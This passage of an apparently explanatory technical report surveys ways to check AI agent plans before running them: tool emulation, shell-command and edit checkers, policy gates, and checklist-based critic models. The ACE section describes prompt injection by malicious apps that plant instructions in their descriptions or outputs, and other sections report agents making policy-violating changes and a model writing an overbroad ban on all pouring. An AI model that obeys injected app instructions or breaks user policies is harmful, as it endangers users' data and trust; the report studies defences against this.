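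*CollabCoder* (Doan, Phung and colleagues, 2026) uses tracing to diagnose failures in programming problems. It first runs the program on real sample tests. If any fail, a model simulates the plan step by step on the failing cases, then the code line by line, and assesses whether the plan and code agree. The system uses these analyses to decide whether to revise the plan or only the code. An earlier system, CodeSIM, also simulates inputs and outputs, but it keeps revising the code when the plan may be at fault.

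With GPT-4o mini, CollabCoder solved 42.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems and CodeSIM solved 36.6%. With GPT-5.2, the scores were 65.2% and 64.3%, a difference of one problem out of 112. CollabCoder still used fewer model calls, 9.7 per problem compared with 13.1, which may be its main benefit for strong models.

CollabCoder's tracing prompt tells the model that the record of failed tests is always correct and must not be questioned. This is sensible for sample tests that come with a problem. But tests written by a model could be wrong, and the same instruction would then force the model to "repair" correct programs. When Doan and colleagues removed the joint analysis and always revised the code, average scores fell by 4 to 5 points. The experiment removed both the tracing and the choice between revising the plan and revising the code, so the result doesn't show how much tracing alone contributes.

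### Tools emulated by a language model

A fixed mock has responses only for the calls someone prepared for, so it may have none if a revised plan calls a different tool. A language model can instead use the tool's documentation to generate a plausible response to any call. ToolEmu, from 2023, used this approach to look for dangerous behavior in agents without connecting them to real bank accounts or devices.

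*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner try out its tool calls in a simulation before the real run. Ordinary software first checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types. A language model then checks for subtler mistakes, such as passing "Apple Inc." to a tool that expects the stock symbol AAPL. If the call seems valid, a model generates a mock response and updates a written summary of the situation, which might now say that a shopping cart holds two apples. At the end, another model compares the summary with a checklist drawn from the user's request.

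If the attempt fails, the planner receives the reasons and tries again from the same starting point. In one example, the attempt failed because the planner had created a folder beside another one instead of inside it. Once an attempt succeeds, Gecko adds the plan to the agent's instructions as guidance for the real run. If every attempt fails, the agent still runs, but without guidance.

The simulation helped every planner that Zhang and colleagues report. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which tests tool use, GPT-4o rose from 76.9% to 84.6% and GPT-5.5 from 75.6% to 81.1%. On τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, GPT-4o rose from 54.2% to 60.7% and GPT-5.5 from 85.5% to 87.9%.

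Unlike the OPAL experiments, this study compares Gecko with other ways of using extra computation. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, GPT-4o alone scored 61.0%. A majority vote over five attempts scored 66.0% and used about 129,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task. Gecko scored 72.0% with about 109,000 tokens per task, so its gain can't come only from more attempts.

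Most of the benefit depended on the final judgment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the judging model with a rule that accepted any attempt containing a tool call, the score fell to 61.5%, almost the same as with no simulation. Removing the checks on arguments lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Those checks caught every error in form and rejected no correct calls, but they caught only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning.

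Zhang and colleagues also measured how much simulated tool responses reduced the judge's accuracy. They gave it successful and failed attempts by GPT-4o, once with responses from the real tools and once with simulated ones. The judge caught 87.5% of the failures in both cases, but its false-positive rate rose from 3.3% with real responses to 8.7% with simulated ones.

This result may not carry over to services with less predictable behavior. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) found a significant gap between real and model-generated responses, and trained a specialized model to imitate real services more closely. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. The version built from documentation alone gave generic error messages where the real server gave specific ones. A planner that learns to respond to the generic messages may mishandle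 the real ones. Documentation helps even less with silent failures, such as when the people-search service ignored a company size written with a hyphen.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested stand-ins for the services that a program depends on. A language model fully reproduced a service's behavior in 93% of cases when it could read the service's code, but in only 18% when it could not. Recorded responses and other fixed methods did so in at most 7% of cases. The 7% figure matters less for OPAL's mocks, because they have to answer questions about only one practice case.

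If the source code isn't available, a simulator can reuse real responses. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) stores the outputs of earlier calls and returns one unchanged when a new call has the same meaning. If the new call differs only in a detail, a model adapts a stored output, and if it differs more, the simulator returns an error. Exact copies of real outputs made up 78.9% of the responses the agent received. But a stored response can be out of date, which matters for tools that report the weather or stock prices.

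Gecko has the same difficulty with airline bookings, because a model can't predict which flights have seats. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent use the real tools for reading data and simulated only the tools that change it. OPAL's tests do roughly the opposite, replacing the models that read the article and letting the program's writes run, presumably on a copy of the data.

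The mixed approach could also work for a plan like the Captain America program. The system would run the real extraction models on the actual article and write the results to a scratch copy of the database. The Analyzer could then inspect those values, including four suspiciously identical birthplaces. The user would have to pay for the extraction before knowing whether the plan was sound, but the system could save the extracted values and reuse them after correcting the program.

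## Deterministic checks on commands, edits and plans

Ordinary software can find some errors by reading the proposed action and looking up a few facts, without the test data that mocks require or the extra model calls needed to emulate tools. These checks are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same answer for the same action in the same situation. They can determine whether code parses (follows the grammar of its language), whether a tool exists, whether the arguments fit the tool's contract, and whether the action breaks a rule that a programmer has written in code.

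### Reading a plan as a tree

To check a code plan, software usually parses it into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program fit together. The short plan below contains two mistakes:

```python
titles = find_names(text, "movie")
for title in titles:
    row = extract(text, title, "Budget")
    add_row(row, database, "movie")
```

Python's own parser can turn this into a tree. In simplified form, the loop becomes:

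```
for each title in titles
    assign to row
        call extract
            variable  text
            variable  title
            constant  "Budget"
    call add_row
        variable  row
        variable  database
        constant  "movie"
```

A missing bracket would stop the parser. If parsing succeeds, the checker compares each call in the tree with the contracts. Here it finds that `add_row` doesn't exist (the tool is `add_rows`) and that `extract` receives text where it requires a list.

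Variables are harder to check than constants. In OPAL's blizzard program, the planner stored `"Country"` in the variable `attribute` and then passed the variable to the tool. A checker that examines only the call gets the variable's name but not its type. To get the type, either the checker has to trace the variable back to its assignment or the planner has to declare a type for every variable.

*PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes scripts to route driverless vehicles around container ports. Before running a script, the system parses it into a syntax tree and checks that the required parts of the routing model are present. It then runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and returns any errors for revision. In 45 tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, every final script ran, and 42 matched an expert's solution. The other three misread the request. In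 one, a vehicle with dangerous goods had to include a certain stretch of road in its route, but the script confined the whole route to that stretch, an error that leaves the syntax tree valid. Hu and colleagues don't report how many scripts the syntax-tree check stopped, so it is unclear how much the check contributed to these results.

### Shell commands

Coding agents also write shell commands, which are lines of text that start a program with options. In `grep -r --color budget`, the program `grep` searches files for a piece of text. The command has one short option, `-r`, and one long option, `--color`.

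Althoubi built a checker for such commands with three tests. The shell's own parser tests the syntax, a search of the computer tests whether the program exists, and a comparison with the program's help text and manual tests the options. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One fifth are valid commands from tldr, a human-curated collection of examples. Althoubi produced the rest by introducing errors of four kinds, in equal numbers:

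| Type of command | Number | Flagged by all three tests | Flagged by syntax and existence tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonexistent program | 1,986 | 100% | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | 1,986 | 100% | 100% |
| Invalid long option | 1,986 | 91.6% | 0% |
| Invalid short option | 1,986 | 91.6% | 0% |
| All invalid commands | 7,944 | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| Valid commands | 1,986 | 10.0% | 0% |

The syntax and existence tests caught half of the errors with no false alarms. The option test raised recall to 95.8% but produced all 198 false alarms. In each case, the program accepted an option that the checker had failed to find in the help text. For about 9% of the tools, the checker could not extract any options, so it let their commands through.

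Althoubi reduced the false alarms by having the checker abstain, which means letting a command through, when the evidence is ambiguous. The ambiguity comes from options with a single dash and several letters. In `grep -rn`, the letters stand for two options, `-r` and `-n`, but in `find -name` they form one. A checker working from help text can easily confuse the two forms. When Althoubi's checker abstained on all single-dash, multi-letter options, the false-positive rate fell from 10.0% to 7.0%, and recall stayed at 95.8%.

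Recall stayed the same only because none of the invented errors had this form. If an agent wrote `find -nmae`, the abstaining checker would let the command through. Abstention probably misses some errors in practice, but this benchmark can't measure how many.

For a deployed agent, Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or existence tests and only warning about doubtful options. Extracting a tool's options the first time can take nearly three seconds, but once the checker has stored them, a check takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

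Even the tests with no false positives need care. The shell's parser rejects incomplete commands, which an agent might send on purpose. The existence test can miss user-defined shortcuts or programs that became available during the session. Althoubi recommends abstaining in these cases too.

### Invented errors and real ones

The checker and the tests that confirmed the benchmark's errors both use the shell's parser, the same search for installed programs, and options extracted from help text and manuals, though Althoubi describes the tests as independent of the checker. The checker's perfect scores for nonexistent programs and malformed syntax therefore follow from how the benchmark defines those errors.

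The 50% recall of the syntax and existence tests also depends on the four groups being equal in size. If nine in ten invalid commands had a wrong option, these two tests would catch only 10% of the errors, while all three tests would catch about 92%. Nobody knows what mix of errors real agents produce. Althoubi tried 42 commands from a Claude model, but all were valid, so they can't be used to test which errors the checker would catch.

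Calls to nonexistent tools, at least, may be rarer than the benchmark implies. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a check that the tools an agent called existed, and it flagged no calls on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. Those tasks use structured tool calls, though, and an agent may make different mistakes in a shell.

Many invalid commands would fail without changing anything if the agent ran them, so checking a single command mainly saves a failed attempt. Checking matters more for a long script, which may move or delete files before it reaches the faulty line.

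None of the three tests shows whether a valid command is the right one. For example, `rm -r backups` parses, names an installed program and uses a real option, so it passes all three even if the user wanted to keep the backups it would delete. This limit helps explain why a signature checker could not replace a critic in an experiment covered in the next section.

### Why the format of an edit matters

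When an agent edits a file, it has to specify both the new text and where to put it. Suppose it wants to raise a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. It could write the edit in either of these ways:

```
Replace line 12 with:    timeout = 60

Find:                    timeout = 30
Replace with:            timeout = 60
```

If someone has added a line at the top of the file since the agent read it, the time limit has moved from line 12 to line 13. The line-number edit overwrites whatever is now on line 12 and reports success, while the search-and-replace edit still finds the right line. If someone has changed the limit to 45, the search-and-replace edit finds no match and the agent receives an error.

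A search-and-replace edit includes a piece of the file as the agent last saw it, which software can compare with the current file. An edit that specifies only a line number has no such text to compare, so even a very good checker could not tell from the edit alone that it targets the wrong line.

Althoubi measured this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. The experiment tested only whether the software put each change in the right place. Before applying an edit, Althoubi changed the file by shifting lines or altering the indentation. The results on these changed files were:

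| Edit format | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search and replace, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Search and replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (quotes the surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The remaining edits failed without changing the file. Another format, which replaces a whole function by name, replaced the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files had several functions with the same name.

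The 99.1% figure is for a one-line shift, and it is about what we should expect, because such a shift puts every line number below it off by one. The figure doesn't measure how often files shift while a real agent is working, and Althoubi examined only nine edits from a real model, too few to estimate this. The experiment is better evidence about the formats, and a smaller test on 55 edits to another codebase gave similar results.

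The zero for exact matching also depends on refusing ambiguous edits. If `timeout = 30` appears twice in a file, the software can refuse the edit or change the first match. When Althoubi had it change the first match, 2.0% of exact-match edits went silently wrong.

Approximate matching looks attractive in the table, but it did much worse on edits that changed two places at once. The quoted passages were shorter, so they were easier to confuse with other code, and 39.3% of these edits went silently wrong. Althoubi's alternative, Robust-Apply, works as follows:

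1. Refuse the edit if the quoted passage is too short to identify a place in the file.
2. Look for an exact match, then for a match that ignores spacing. Apply the edit if there is only one.
3. Otherwise, find the two most similar passages. Apply the edit to the better one only if it is at least 90% similar and beats the other by at least 20 percentage points.
4. Refuse the edit in all other cases.

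This procedure made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. An agent can usually reread the file and try again after a refusal, so this trade-off seems reasonable unless later tests would reliably catch a misplaced edit.

The same idea can apply to a database. An instruction to delete row 508 will delete whatever is in that row, but if the instruction also specifies that the title must be *Interstellar*, the software can check the title before deleting the row.

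### Rules about the state of a system

A checker can catch some errors only by looking at the data that an action would change. Reddy and colleagues studied this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the cancellation tool works on any reservation, even one that the airline's policy forbids the agent to cancel. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent.

Four gates read the database before the agent changes it. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, booking time, insurance and flight status allow it. The others check baggage charges, the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read the records it is about to change. With these gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test wasn't repeated, and the uncertainty range for the gain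 runs from almost zero to 21 points. The gates were written for the same 50 tasks they were tested on, so gains on new tasks could be smaller.

Most of the effect came from the cancellation gate, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. It was particularly useful on a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation, because it relies on the database rather than on what the customer says. On that task, the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with the gate and in at most one of 16 without it.

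By contrast, 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate blocked were part of the correct solution. A deterministic check can be consistently wrong, and someone has to compare its decisions with known answers to find out.

Correctly blocking an action doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted way to proceed and failed all five attempts. Extra gates didn't improve results on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes.

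### Turning written policies into gates

Writing every gate by hand is slow, so several systems have a language model translate a written policy into rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average. The difficult part is writing correct code to test a condition such as "is a family member", which someone still has to do.

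Wang and colleagues first wrote rules by hand from the risk descriptions in the same dataset they used for testing. They report that these rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code. They counted 333 flagged programs, 58 of them harmless according to a human review. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

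They then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules from a tenth of the examples. Its rules caught 87.26% of risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad. For example, o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often such rules are defective. In its system, a model matches each sentence of a policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should restrict. Ordinary software then checks the draft rules. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 drafts for the airline tasks and 7 of 53 for the retail tasks because they could not work as written. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two for proving identity, until the customer had proved theirs.

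A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy it is meant to enforce. One telephone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules on recorded conversations that had ended successfully. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

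With the corrected rules, Yu and colleagues tested an agent that ran on a small open model from the Gemma family. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

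The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the drop in violations is large. Its size depends partly on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate was 36.8% instead of 66.3%. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two rules that the system had never extracted from the policy.

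*VeriGuard*, by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), adds a mathematical proof. A model writes a policy as a Python function, along with conditions the function must satisfy, and a verification program proves that it satisfies them. The proof covers only those conditions, which the model may have written incorrectly. When the agent runs, a model also extracts the function's inputs, and a mistake there could make a correct function give the wrong answer.

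On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against attacks, VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. A model that simply judged whether each action followed the policy also reduced it to zero, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. It completed 63.3% when VeriGuard stopped just the offending tool call and told the agent which policy it had broken, and 38.1% when VeriGuard only blocked the action.

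### Checking where a plan sends data

The gates above check one action at a time, but a plan can be harmful even if each step is allowed. Loading a user's bank details and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the bank details may not be.

*ACE*, a paper that Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2026, describes a system of the same name that checks such combinations before anything runs. The system is designed for assistants that use apps from outside developers, some of whom may be malicious. An app can attempt a prompt injection by placing instructions in its description or output in the hope that the planner will follow them.

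To prevent this, ACE has the planner write a complete program from the user's request alone, without information about any app. The program uses placeholder tools, such as a document loader and a text summarizer. A model then matches each placeholder to an installed app, considering one app at a time so that one app's description can't stop it from choosing another. The apps' outputs can affect values in the program but can't add steps to it.

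Software then checks where the data would go. Each app has a clearance, which is a set of labels such as "financial" or "personal", and data from an app takes on that app's labels. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result has the labels of both. An app may receive data only if its clearance includes every label on that data. Bank details are labelled "financial", so the software rejects a plan that passes them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data.

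Loops and branches make this harder. Consider the following example, simplified from the paper:

```python
message = ""
for i in range(4):
    network_send(message)
    message = load_bank_details()
```

The program sends an empty message the first time through the loop and the bank details the second time. A checker that read the lines once from top to bottom would miss the leak, so ACE's checker re-analyzes the loop until the labels stop changing. A program can also reveal a secret without copying it, for instance by writing 0 or 1 depending on the secret's value. The checker therefore adds the labels of a branch's condition to everything the program assigns inside that branch.

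To make this analysis manageable, ACE allows only a restricted form of Python. The planner must declare the type of every variable, and it can't use ordinary lists or dictionaries, so the film programs earlier in this report would need rewriting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even with these limits, Python is too complex for them to prove that the check catches every leak.

With ACE, no attacker's app ran in 1,054 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections. In 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench, attackers' apps ran three times, each time because the app suited the user's request. This protection made ACE somewhat less useful. On InjecAgent, it called the right app in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a separate set of database questions, it gave the correct final result 81.0% of the time with GPT-4o.

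These security results come mainly from fixing the plan in advance. The experiments counted only whether attackers' apps ran, so we don't know how often the data-flow check misses leaky plans or rejects harmless ones. Fixing the plan also doesn't prevent apps from returning false answers. ACE reported a type error when a malicious taxi app returned a sentence instead of a fare, but it would have accepted a false fare if it were a number.

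## Critic models that follow a checklist

Ordinary software can determine whether a call fits a tool's contract, but usually not whether it is the right call for the user's request. A critic model can attempt the second judgment because it can read both the request and the tool's documentation. The simplest way to use a critic is to show it the planned code, ask what is wrong, and have the planner revise. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, does this with one model that drafts, criticizes and rewrites its own output. Because the critic has no list of things to look for, it may miss the real error or object to something harmless.

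In *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), the critic first writes a checklist for the task and then judges the code against it. The team, from the defense technology company Anduril Industries, designed the method for agents that get only one attempt. The system may revise a program several times, but it runs only one version, once.

### How RubricRefine works

1. The critic receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, and writes a checklist for this task. The checklist stays the same in every later round.
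2. The planner writes a program.
3. The critic reads the program without running it. It marks each item on the checklist as a pass or a fail, gives reasons, suggests fixes, and scores the program from 1 to 10.
4. If the score is below 10, the planner receives the critic's comments along with the request, the documentation, the checklist and its last program, and writes a new version.
5. The loop stops at a score of 10, after two rounds in a row without a better score, or after five rounds.
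6. The system runs the program with the highest score.

The same model plays both roles, with different prompts. Under the scoring prompt, a program that omits a required step can score at most 4 points, and one with any critical error can score at most 7. A score of 8 or 9 means only minor problems remain.

If no draft reaches 10, the best one runs anyway. RubricRefine therefore uses a critic but not a gate.

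The checklist covers four types of rule. The examples below come from the sort of travel task that the next example describes.

| Rule type | What the critic checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | The program uses the documented tool for each step | Adding up the cost by hand when there is a budget tool |
| Call signature | The arguments match the documented names, number and form | Leaving the date out of a flight search |
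| Data provenance | Every value comes from the request or from an earlier tool | Making up a hotel price |
| Output contract | The result has the form the user asked for | Printing "Total: 615" when the task requires only the number |

Of the four violations, only the missing date would normally stop the program with an error.

### The hotel without a pool

In one task, the agent has to plan a three-night trip from city E to city B. It must choose the cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel that has a gym but no pool, and return the total cost. A planner might search like this:

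```python
flights = find_flights("E", "B", "2023-11-10")
hotels = book_hotel("B", "gym", "-pool")
```

`book_hotel` returns the hotels that have every feature in the call, and doesn't book anything despite its name. Given "-pool", it looks for a hotel with a feature literally named "-pool" and returns an empty list, whereas some search engines treat a minus sign as "without". A signature checker would pass the call because the tool accepts any number of preferences as text.

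In the example that LeVine and colleagues give, the critic marks "-pool" as a failure and suggests searching for hotels with a gym and then removing those with a pool:

```python
hotels = [h for h in book_hotel("B", "gym")
          if "pool" not in h["preferences"]]
```

This leaves one hotel, at 150 a night. Three nights and the cheaper flight, at 165, come to 615. The critic gives the new version a 10, and the system runs it.

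In a log published by Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, an agent working without a critic made the same mistake. The code ran without an error because the planner had written it to return no answer if the list of hotels was empty. Otherwise, searching the empty list for the cheapest hotel would have crashed the program and exposed the problem. The agent noticed that it had no answer and repeated the same call. When that failed too, it read the tool's source code and filtered the hotels itself. An agent that can look at its results and try again can therefore recover from some silent failures, but doing so takes extra steps.

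### Results on M3ToolEval

The hotel task comes from M3ToolEval, a benchmark from the paper in which Wang and colleagues proposed that planners write Python. The benchmark has 82 handwritten tasks in five domains, and most require several calls to several tools. LeVine and colleagues used 48 tasks from four of the domains, leaving out web browsing. A program succeeds if its output exactly matches the expected answer.

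The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two smaller open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each model attempted the whole set 10 times with each method. The token counts are for GPT-4.1 alone.

| Method | Mean success | Range across models | Tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single pass | 0.62 | 0.46–0.74 | 814 |
| Best of five drafts, rated by the model | 0.62 | 0.51–0.75 | 5,987 |
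| Free-form self-critique (Self-Refine) | 0.64 | 0.60–0.71 | 18,375 |
| Best of five drafts, rated with a task-specific checklist | 0.69 | 0.50–0.77 | 53,476 |
| Revision after real execution (Self-Debug) | 0.74 | 0.65–0.79 | 2,483 |
| Revision with a fixed checklist | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 | 12,748 |
| Revision with a task-specific checklist (RubricRefine) | 0.86 | 0.84–0.88 | 27,877 |

RubricRefine did best on every model. Unlike the OPAL experiments, this experiment controls for the number of attempts, since Self-Refine also had up to five rounds. Free-form criticism lowered the scores of five of the seven models by 3 to 6 points and raised those of the two open models by 21 points each. The fixed checklist, the same for every task, beat free-form criticism clearly on six models and by an insignificant margin on Gemma. Writing a new checklist for each task added another 8 points on average.

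More surprisingly, Self-Debug scored 12 points lower even though it could run a program, read the error message, revise the program and run it again, which the one-attempt rule forbids. LeVine and colleagues explain that Self-Debug retries only after an exception, an error that stops the program. Most failing programs ran to the end and printed a wrong answer, so they never triggered a retry.

This is a fairly weak form of execution feedback. Ai2's agent recovered because it looked at the values its code had produced, and a version of Self-Debug that did the same might have closed some of the gap. Even so, Self-Debug raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.65 to 0.75 with about three times as many tokens as a single pass. RubricRefine reached 0.85 but used 34 times as many tokens as a single pass and took 30 seconds per task instead of 1.7. At the prices LeVine and colleagues assumed, RubricRefine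 costs about 14 cents per task, compared with 0.4 cents for a single pass.

Revising a draft also worked better than choosing among drafts, even with the same type of checklist. The difference was largest for Gemma, which scored 0.50 when the critic chose the best of five drafts and 0.85 when the critic guided revisions. Gemma's first attempts at travel tasks succeeded only 3% of the time, so five drafts rarely included a correct program.

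### Which tasks improved

The gains varied widely across the four groups of tasks. The table gives the success rates of three models with a single pass and with RubricRefine.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemma | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel planning (15 tasks) | 0.47 → 0.89 | 0.03 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.79 |
| Message decoding (8) | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| DNA sequences (8) | 0.69 → 0.95 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
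| Trade calculations (17) | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.96 |

LeVine and colleagues argue that the checklist helps in proportion to how much data the tools pass to each other. Tools pass the most data in travel planning, where flight and hotel prices feed into a budget, and the least in trade calculations. The pattern holds for the OpenAI models and roughly for the open ones, but not for Sonnet 4.6, where about three quarters of the extra successes came from trade calculations. Sonnet was already good at travel planning, so the checklist had less to fix there.

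The results were stable across repeated trials on these 48 tasks, but the trials don't show whether the results would be similar on other tasks. There is some reason to think the method fits this benchmark unusually well.

The paper's main example of a silent failure is a decoding task. According to the instruction, someone converted a message to hexadecimal, a code that uses the digits and the letters a to f, and then applied a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter by two places. GPT-4.1's first draft undid the cipher and then the hexadecimal. The critic gave it 3 out of 10 for using the wrong order. The planner swapped the two calls, scored 10, and got KMPP, the answer the benchmark expects.

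But the first draft had followed the instruction, since a cipher applied last in the encoding should be undone first in the decoding. The benchmark's string, 4d4f5252, decodes to KMPP only in the other order, so the mistake is probably in the task's wording. The benchmark scored the critic's revised program as right, but a user who meant what the instruction said would have got the wrong answer from it.

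The prompts may explain how the critic produced the benchmark's order. The general prompt for writing checklists includes the sample call `caesar_decode(message=decoded, shift=2)`, which is nearly identical to the last step of the repaired program. Other prompts contain rules about how to call `book_hotel` and how to print the result of a DNA task. LeVine and colleagues probably refined the prompts with these tasks in mind. The single-pass planner received the same coding prompt as RubricRefine's planner, so hints in that prompt don't explain the gap. Hints in the critic's prompts could explain part of it, so the gains may be smaller with unfamiliar tools.

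### What a score of 10 is worth

The loop stops at a score of 10, so a faulty program that gets this score is not revised further. LeVine and colleagues pooled 580 programs that Gemma had written and scored during revision. Of the 329 that received a 10, 13% did not work.

Other critics also seem to have passed many of the wrong programs. With Sonnet 4.6, 99% of tasks ended in the second round, nearly all with a perfect score of 10, yet 12% of the final programs gave a wrong answer. Most of those wrong programs must therefore have scored 10.

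False alarms seem to have been even more common. Sonnet's critic accepted almost no first drafts, although 74% of Sonnet's single-pass programs were correct. GPT-4.1's critic accepted 35% of first drafts, while 65% of GPT-4.1's single-pass programs were correct. Unless the first drafts were much worse than the single-pass programs, both critics rejected many correct drafts.

In this design, a false alarm usually leads to only one more revision, and the revisions did far more good than harm overall. If the same critic instead blocked every program that scored below 10, it would block a large share of the correct ones.

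Scores below 10 are a poor guide to quality, at least for Gemma. All of its programs that scored around 8 failed, while 60% of those that scored around 6 worked. This does little harm during revision, because every score below 10 leads to another draft, but it matters more when the critic chooses among finished drafts. Even a 10 was less reliable in that setting, where 77% of Gemma's top-scoring drafts worked. On travel tasks, 13 sets of five drafts included one with a perfect score, and the chosen draft failed in all 13.

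The critics for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were more consistent across the whole range of scores. Still, given a random working program and a random failing one, GPT-4.1's critic would rank the working one higher only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Almost all of the improvement came from the first revision. On the four OpenAI models, that revision, in the second round, raised the success rate by 17 points, and further rounds added almost nothing. Extra rounds lowered o3-mini's success rate on trade calculations.

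### Which rules matter, and who applies them

LeVine and colleagues removed each type of rule in turn from both the planner's and critic's prompts. The full system scored 0.825 with GPT-4o and 0.883 with GPT-4.1 mini in these runs.

| Rules removed | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.825 | 0.883 |
| Call signature | 0.767 | 0.738 |
| Tool choice | 0.813 | 0.725 |
| Output contract | 0.810 | 0.860 |
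| Data provenance | 0.840 | 0.854 |

Only the call-signature rules made a reliable difference on both models. Tool-choice rules helped the weaker model but not GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o can already infer the right tool from the documentation. The effects of the other two types of rule could be due to chance.

The data-provenance rules made surprisingly little difference, given that LeVine and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to catching errors in how data moves between tools. They point out that the rules overlap, so removing one type may leave others that catch the same mistake. For example, several parts of the checklist cover the order of calls. The test shows which rules the system can do without, but not which errors it catches.

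Software can check call signatures exactly. In tests on the four OpenAI models, LeVine and colleagues replaced the critic with a syntax-tree checker that looks mainly at these signatures. When its comments guided the revisions, average success rose from about 0.66 to 0.72, about 30% of the gain that the critic produced.

The signature checker couldn't detect "-pool", calls in the wrong order, or a correct program for a different task. When it chose the best of five drafts instead of guiding revisions, success fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, below the rate for a single pass. It may have penalized harmless differences, such as giving arguments by position instead of by name, and so chosen a neat but wrong draft. The paper doesn't test combining the two, with software checking the signatures and the critic checking everything else.

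In the main experiments, the same model served as both planner and critic, so both might make the same mistakes. LeVine and colleagues tried one mixed pair, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the critic. It averaged 0.861 over three trials, compared with 0.852 over ten trials when GPT-4.1 did both jobs. The difference is much smaller than the variation between trials, so the gain doesn't depend on using the same model twice. One pairing isn't enough to tell whether mixed pairs catch more errors in general.

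### When the documentation is wrong

The critic's only information about the tools is their documentation. To test how much this matters, LeVine and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same 48 tasks with the same tools but worse documentation. They either shortened each tool's description or replaced the parameter names with `arg0`, `arg1` and so on. This run was separate from the main experiment, so the scores below are comparable only with each other.

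| Documentation | Single pass | RubricRefine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 0.713 | 0.831 |
| Last 25% of each description removed | 0.377 | 0.592 |
| Last 50% removed | 0.365 | 0.550 |
| Last 75% removed | 0.352 | 0.560 |
| Parameter names replaced | 0.600 | 0.421 |

RubricRefine still raised success by about 20 points when the descriptions were shortened. But with a quarter of the text missing, it scored lower than a single pass with complete documentation. A developer who has to choose would do better to fix the documentation before adding a critic.

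Wrong parameter names reversed the benefit. The likely reason is visible in a flight search:

```python
find_flights("E", "B", "2023-11-10")                  # works
find_flights(arg0="E", arg1="B", arg2="2023-11-10")   # fails
```

The first call passes its values in the right order, so it works regardless of the parameter names in the documentation. But the critic's prompts require named arguments for tools like this one, with names that match the documentation. The critic therefore marks the working call as a failure, and the planner rewrites it with the documented names, which the real tool doesn't recognize.

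A looser rule about named arguments might have avoided much of this damage, but a critic would still enforce a contract that was wrong. A program can therefore agree with the documentation, get a passing score and still be incorrect. OPAL's two conflicting contracts for relation extraction show how easily an error in a contract can get into a prompt.

LeVine and colleagues suggest comparing the documented signatures with the tools' actual definitions before writing the checklist. This would catch the wrong names, since software can read the real names from the code. They also suggest treating a large difference between the first draft and the revised program as a warning sign, but they didn't test either idea.

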